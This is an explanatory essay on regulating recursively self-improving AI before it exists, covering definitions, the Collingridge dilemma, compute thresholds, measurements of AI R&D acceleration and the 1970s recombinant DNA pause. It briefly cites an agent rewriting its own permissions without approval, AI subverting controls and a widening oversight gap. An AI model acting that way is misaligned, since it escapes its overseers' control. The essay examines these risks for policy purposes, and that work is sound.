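# Regulating self-improving AI before it exists

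## What self-improving AI means and why the timing of regulation is hard

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed it since the 1950s, mostly as a thought experiment. Legislators are now weighing bans, pauses and reporting requirements, although nobody has yet shown an AI system that can design and train a better successor entirely without people. Anticipatory regulation is the use of rules that take effect before the capability they address exists, or before anyone uses it. It raises the questions of whether a law can govern a capability nobody has built yet, and whether it should.

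Whether it can is mostly a matter of definition and checking: a legislature has to describe the thing well enough for an inspector to recognise it, and the inspector has to be able to look. Whether it should depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. On September 3, 2026 the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced a bill that makes two different bets on timing. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, which most people place in the future, and it would pause advanced AI development, which is going on now, until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The border between future and present is itself in dispute. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

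### Three things that often share one name

AI research automation means that AI does the coding, runs the experiments and makes the decisions involved in developing new AI models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) split this work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. A company can automate a little of this, say by asking a model for hypotheses, or hand all of it to teams of artificial researchers, so there is no natural point at which automation begins.

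Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which better AI does more research, or does it faster, and that research produces better AI. Automation doesn't guarantee that the loop speeds up, since a lab could automate much of its work and still find that each round improves the AI less than the last.

Autonomous self-modification is a narrower term. It means that a system changes its own code, weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), goals or controls without human approval. An agent that rewrites its own permissions without approval is an example, even if it gets no smarter. Conversely, a company could run a very fast recursive improvement loop without autonomous self-modification if engineers approved every new model and no system edited itself.

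Researchers do not use the term "self-improvement" consistently. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version in later rounds. That definition hardly fits a model that helps engineers train a separate successor. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found "self-improvement" applied to models that correct their own drafts, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that do AI research. A statute that regulated "self-improvement" without defining it would cover a chatbot that corrects its own answer.

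Chen and colleagues put the most weight on whether a system improves against a fixed, external test or also changes the test. They also ask whether a person reviews each change, a person only audits the results, or nobody checks. In nearly all the papers they surveyed, the test is fixed and a person audits the results. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the survey could cover only what companies publish, and the most advanced work is probably the least public.

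Even specialists can mean different things by self-improving AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an October 2026 event that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. The participants soon realised that they had to define the term. Does it count if AI speeds up the whole process but humans still do some of the steps? Conitzer thinks that already seems true today. Does it count if AI does everything except supply the hardware, or if humans approve steps they no longer understand? A legislator drafting a definition has to answer the same questions, and each answer changes when the law starts to apply.

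### Good's argument, and why no program need rewrite itself

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good described using a good enough machine to design a better one. Most people cite his 1965 version of the idea.

Good, quoted by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argues, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever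 need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But Good (1962) wanted there to eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the outcome depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Economists measure this with r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. If R is the research effort spent so far, software efficiency grows as R^r. The AI workforce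 grows in proportion to that efficiency, so R grows at a rate proportional to R^r. If r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If those values held and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They acknowledge that the data are thin, and that shortages of computing power, a lack of data or a few hard-to-automate tasks could slow the loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, and training runs today can take three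 months or more. This seems a good reason to doubt the most extreme growth projections. It is less reassuring for a legislature, because Ord also finds growth paths that stay finite but are still faster than exponential.

Good's argument requires only that machines do the designing, not that a program rewrite its own code. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, read it as a feedback process that need not run through any single program. Eric Drexler, in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, likewise placed the recursion in the technology as a whole, driven by automated research and development. The idea of a self-rewriting program does have a respectable source in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that may change any part of itself once it has proved that the change helps. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026)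 traces its modern descendants, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replace the proof with tests. *ReSI* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as editing its own code and checking each edit on coding benchmarks.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account of the other routes and separates three mechanisms. First, AI can write better code and produce better designs, including chip designs, for the next generation of AI. Second, it can produce data, such as proofs, tools or worked solutions, from which the next model learns. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess this way, learning from its own games while its underlying design stayed the same. Third, groups of AI systems can specialise and use the resources this saves to specialise further, though Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this matters for today's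 systems. A ban on programs that edit themselves would still allow the second and third mechanisms and most of the first.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can still control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. They learn about the harms later, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Power is as much an obstacle as money at that stage, because firms, workers and users have arranged their affairs around the technology and will resist change.

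Collingridge still thought control was possible. Since early decisions will often be wrong, Collingridge advised favoring those that are easy to reverse: keep several options open, avoid large fixed costs, and choose technologies whose errors show up quickly. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice. They also point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide which people count as affected, or how those people would get any influence over the outcome.

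Despite this dilemma, societies have managed some technological risks fairly well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, identifies conditions under which they have done so. One is that a new technology causes familiar harms, as when a new factory process emits a known pollutant. Another is that the dangerous equipment sits in a few facilities with competent operators, as in nuclear power. A third is that the danger arises in the research itself, where public funders can attach conditions or withdraw funding. The article lists artificial intelligence among the harder cases, "weakly defined" technologies, in which one name refers to many different activities and rules tend to cover too much or too little.

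Self-improving AI has mixed results on these tests. The work needs large data centers and only a handful of companies lead it, which makes it easier to control. But private money pays for most of it, so a public funder has little to withhold, and the companies hold much of the evidence about how far automation has gone internally. Regulating late, the second half of the dilemma, may also be harder than usual. Regulators limited car exhaust decades after cars became common, and the limits still worked, but Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins.

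Speed is a separate difficulty, which writers on technology law call the pacing problem. The encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* describes it as the idea that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. A regulator could know exactly what to do and still be too slow. With most technologies, the gap grows because people invent faster than legislatures act. With recursive self-improvement, the technology itself would speed up invention, which is why Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

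The precautionary principle is one answer to missing knowledge, and it has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. This permits early action but requires very little. The strong form, which appears in the 1998 Wingspread Statement from a meeting of scientists and environmental advocates, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. On the strictest reading, the activity stays forbidden until its backers have shown it to be safe.

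For self-improving AI, the weak form of the precautionary principle would support reporting duties today, and the strong form would support a ban until developers can prove that they keep control. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong form gives no guidance when inaction is also risky, because it then forbids every option. Good's 1965 paper illustrates the problem, since Good thought the danger lay in *not* building the machine. The weak form is easier to defend because it allows regulators to weigh the risks on both sides, but it leaves most of the decision to them.

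### What a rule can attach to

Someone who wants to regulate early still has to choose what the rule takes hold of. There are five candidates.

- An input: the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from March, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts AI safeguards.
- An activity: the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make dangerous viruses more transmissible.
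- A capability: the Sanders bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", in the words of a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.
- A purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a factory make a toxic chemical for medicine and forbids it to make the same chemical for a weapon.
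- An effect: an emission standard limits what comes out of a car's exhaust, whatever engine produces it.

The input that AI rules most often use is training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second measures a machine's speed.) A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens, or word fragments, it trains on, and then by six. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

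Compute is an attractive basis for a threshold because developers can calculate it before training starts and because it requires chips and electricity, which are hard to hide. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given result has fallen about threefold a year, and perhaps faster for recent models. At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take about 4 × 10^22 in five years, far below the threshold. A threshold on training compute also excludes the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers, where much of the work in a recursive loop would happen.

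A capability rule targets the danger more directly, but someone has to measure the capability. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, and 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Researchers still doubted that anyone could draw a good red line. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion that people worry about. An activity rule avoids some of this trouble, but enforcing it requires access to companies' internal work. A company can use a model for AI research without ever releasing it, so *Comprehension Audits* points out that duties which begin at public release miss this risk altogether.

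Past and present attempts to act early offer some evidence on how these choices work out. Biologists paused recombinant DNA research, and governments later paused funding for experiments on dangerous viruses. Legislatures banned human cloning before anyone could do it. States wrote treaties on chemical weapons and on blinding lasers. For AI there are company thresholds, a few enacted laws, several bills and some proposals for a treaty. These cases are worth comparing because they differ in what the rule attached to and in whether anyone could check compliance. International inspectors visit chemical plants, for example, while the protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors. The list leaves out technologies that nobody tried to regulate early, so the cases can show how early rules succeed or fail, but not how often.

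## How far AI already improves AI, and how this is measured

As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google, runs many of the experiments and sometimes suggests the next step in an investigation. People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. The most thorough outside study of how much this speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

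AI already helps to build better AI, but it is less clear whether each round now speeds up the next. Published figures for the speed-up range from none to about twelvefold, partly because they measure different things. The largest come from staff estimates and counts of code, and the smallest come from measuring the progress of the models themselves.

### The share of code that AI writes

The simplest measure is the share of a company's newly merged code that was written by a model rather than a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

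Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. A model that writes fifty lines where a careful engineer would write ten raises the figure without being more useful.

The measure also leaves out who directed the work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt (2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). A company can quote the share of code written by AI to impress investors, or the share of changes that needed a human to stay outside a rule on automated research. It can also adjust the definitions, for example by counting code as human-written whenever an engineer has edited a line of it.

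### What AI can do in tests

A second approach is to test models on tasks. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to complete each of a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore fails about half the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and it may finish the others much faster than a person would.

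Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for a Claude model from March 2024, an hour and a half for a model from a year later, and 12 hours for one from a year after that. It puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, so 12 hours would become 96 hours.

METR can't easily check whether this has happened, because its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can score, unlike a lot of research. A developer could inflate its score by training on similar tasks, or lower it by testing with poor tools and leaving out its strongest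 internal model.

Some of Anthropic's tests come closer to research. In one, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model as much as it can. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude made it about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

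The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had erred, and a Claude model did the judging, so these figures are weak evidence on whether Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, because both faced the same test.

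### How much faster researchers work

Companies can also ask their staff how much more they produce with AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Staff have since given informal estimates of about twelve times as much, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

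It is hard to know how far to trust these numbers. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and how they were framed, and noted that people are poorly calibrated when answering such questions. Respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, which gets harder the longer they have used it. They may also count work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent that much of an engineer's time on them, so the estimate doesn't measure what the fixes were worth. A company that wanted a particular answer could also choose which teams to ask, or ask about the tasks where AI helps most.

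A randomised trial measures how AI affects people's speed without relying on their own estimates. Researchers collect real tasks, decide by chance which ones people may use AI for, and compare how long they take. When METR did this with experienced programmers in early 2025, the programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys. But trials suit short, separate tasks better than a working day spent directing a dozen agents. A company running a trial also has to let people work without AI for a while, and it can pick tasks that exaggerate or hide the effect.

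Even a perfect measure of how fast researchers work would not show how fast AI is progressing, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need computing power.

### METR's estimate for a whole company

METR therefore began instead with how fast the models were improving. A small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks inside the company between mid-August and late October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

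The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and on evidence it could not publish, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

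Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference between the all-developer figure and the original estimate: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. The internal models released to staff since then are hard to reconcile with that explanation, but a jump may still be part of it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

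The least certain part is how much of this acceleration is due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but says other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

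If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubling in the pace of progress. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four with no extra growth in compute, algorithms have to contribute three units, triple what they did before. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, it grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. The figure today would have to be higher, perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

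Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for *training*, but a company also uses compute for experiments. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone then makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. After accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, a regulatory limit on compute for experiments would slow research more than it would if the 80% figure were correct.

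### Evidence from other companies

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. On OpenAI's scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

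The sharp bend in the data may have little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving a pretraining problem would explain the sharp bend well, whereas help from AI would more likely build up gradually. Both may have happened, and data from a few more models should make it easier to distinguish their effects.

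Loss has other limits as a measure. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its models far more capable while keeping their loss steady. Outsiders also can't verify results on a private test set. Neither Epoch AI's broader capability index nor a similar one from METR shows the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss curve, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

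Google DeepMind's October report is the clearest evidence against a general speed-up. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if research is getting harder, because AI could then supply a large part of each year's progress while the pace stays the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have been making only the undisputed point that AI helps to build its successors.

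AI progress can accelerate because people find a better training method, without any feedback loop. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI's August 2026 reading showed no acceleration.

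AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by a substantial but poorly known amount, but nobody seems to have shown the same for the industry as a whole.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

A doubling of speed could be the start of an explosion or a single step up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a way to tell the two apart, borrowed in spirit from the study of epidemics. An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. Burtsev defines a similar number for AI research:

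R_AI = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration to reach the next model. The last term, σ, is how quickly research gets harder as the models improve. If R_AI is above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one later, and if it is below 1, the effect of each improvement dies away.

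A simple example shows how much depends on experiments. In a hypothetical lab, AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. We assume that r, the returns to research effort described in the previous section, is 1.5, which is within the range of published estimates. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, times as much effort as the last. It also doubles the AI workforce, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

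If labour were all that mattered, research would now go twice as fast, and the next doubling would take 1.59/2, or 79%, as long. But suppose experiments matter as much as they do in Tadepalli's formula. Twice the labour on the same chips makes research only 1.46 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 8% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the two labs diverge quickly:

| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if only labour matters | Months needed if experiments also matter |
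|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Third | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 8.3 |

The AI is equally good in both labs, but in Burtsev's terms, R_AI is 1.5 for the first and about 0.83 for the second. A lucky discovery would compound in the first lab and gradually lose its effect in the second.

Real labs fall somewhere in between. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and companies keep buying chips, so the bottleneck loosens. But a new model takes months to train. In Burtsev's model, an improvement can grow at most R_AI-fold per development cycle, however fast the research goes, so the first lab could not keep shortening its doubling time forever. The loop can also stop if research becomes so hard that R_AI drops back below 1.

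Two of Burtsev's results show why regulators could struggle to detect a self-sustaining loop. First, rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a loop. A company can progress quickly just by spending more, and a loop that has only just become self-sustaining looks like ordinary acceleration. Second, companies that are each below the self-sustaining threshold of 1 can together be above it if they learn from one another's discoveries, so a regulator who examined them one at a time would miss the loop.

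METR's findings are therefore stronger evidence about some parts of the loop than others. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than it had seemed. There is less evidence about the second, where a doubling of speed without a shortage of compute rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. Evidence about the third comes from methods such as reinforcement learning, which produced some recent progress by making research more productive. This suggests that extra effort improves AI slightly more than expected. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is likely to come sooner, but that an explosion afterwards is "far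 from inevitable".

Others draw stronger conclusions. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding deserves some weight, since METR saw internal data its critics haven't. But Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR could look for them. A one-year extrapolation from one year of data is also fragile, especially when that year's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

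### What companies could be asked to report

Better data would help settle some of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics. Some overlap with the tests, surveys and trials above. The rest mostly concern how a company is run, and whether people still understand and control the work. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because AI leaves detailed logs and can help with checking. It could also widen the gap, because AI produces more work than people can review.

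Each of these metrics has gaps, and a company could distort every one of them:

| Metric | What it misses | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether a review was careful | Log quick approvals as oversight |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Managers who simply follow AI advice | Keep a human signature on every decision |
| Number of researchers | Automation at a company that is still hiring | Move staff to other job titles or to contractors |
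| How compute is divided among uses | How productively each team uses it | Relabel projects that serve several purposes |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff | Changes in chip prices and salaries | Shift costs to other budgets |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Incidents nobody detects | Define incidents narrowly, or look less hard |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Whether systems stay within the list | Grant very broad permissions |

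Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, since one can make up for the weakness of another. For instance, a company that shifted researchers to other job titles would still show a rising share of spending on compute. They also suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. This would partly answer Anthropic's objection that disclosure helps competitors.

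Anthropic has started to publish some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. In it, Anthropic also promises to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. So far such access depends on the company's consent. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

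## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Biologists have twice paused research because of what it might create. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. No organism made in such experiments was known to have caused an outbreak before either pause.

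The pause on recombinant DNA research lasted seven months and led to rules that loosened as evidence came in. The pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years. The government has since replaced the rules that came out of that second pause twice, and in November 2026 laboratories were still waiting for instructions on how to apply the latest version.

### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists pointed out that the bacteria might escape, settle in people and spread genes that cause cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer worked out a simple way to insert foreign genes into *E. coli*, which then copies them each time it divides. Many laboratories would soon be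 able to do experiments like Berg's.

The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next.

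The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have kept to the moratorium. This was easier than it sounds, because few laboratories had the skills to break it and it covered only a short list of experiments until a meeting months away.

### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted, while others wanted strict controls. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for any harm, which seems to have helped them agree.

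The participants replaced the moratorium with a sliding scale, under which experiments with a higher estimated risk required stronger containment. Most work could resume, but they thought a few experiments should still wait, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted the use of bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory, which made the compromise possible.

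NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976, with two scales of containment. The physical scale ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench with good practice, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and showers. The biological scale ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a weakened strain, in which no more than one cell in 100 million should be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals and people.

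The required containment depended on the source of the DNA. DNA from bacteria that already swapped genes with *E. coli* needed only P1 and EK1. Random fragments of primate DNA needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because viruses hidden in primate DNA seemed more likely to infect humans. A laboratory with less physical containment could therefore compensate by using a bacterium less able to survive outside the laboratory.

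A made-up example shows why two barriers are better than one. Suppose an accident releases a billion EK2 bacteria and one in 100 million can preserve the foreign DNA. About ten will do so. If a better building cuts the release a thousandfold, the expected number falls to 0.01, or one such cell per hundred accidents. This assumes that the barriers fail independently, which would not be true if a worker used the wrong strain in a leaky cabinet.

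The risk estimates behind the table were mostly guesses, but scientists could test them because they were about specific things, such as whether a weakened strain survives in the gut.

### Who had to comply, and what Asilomar left out

NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, and compliance is still "a term and condition of award" for the institutions it supports (NIH, 2026). Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, and many companies said they would follow them voluntarily. Each institution set up a biosafety committee to review its own experiments. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, including some that would have covered private laboratories, but passed none.

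Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause, and in July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on work at P3 and above, which it later extended. It also appointed a panel of residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the panel recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council agreed and passed an ordinance that covered everyone doing the research in the city, regardless of who funded it.

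The Cambridge panel is good evidence that people outside a field can judge a technical dispute if they have enough time. It also considered whether the people living near a laboratory should have a say, a question that Asilomar had largely missed.

The Asilomar organisers had deliberately limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. That probably made agreement possible in under four days, but it also meant that the resulting rules dealt with careless scientists much better than with malicious ones. Legislatures later addressed part of the ethical question in laws on human embryos.

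### How the rules loosened

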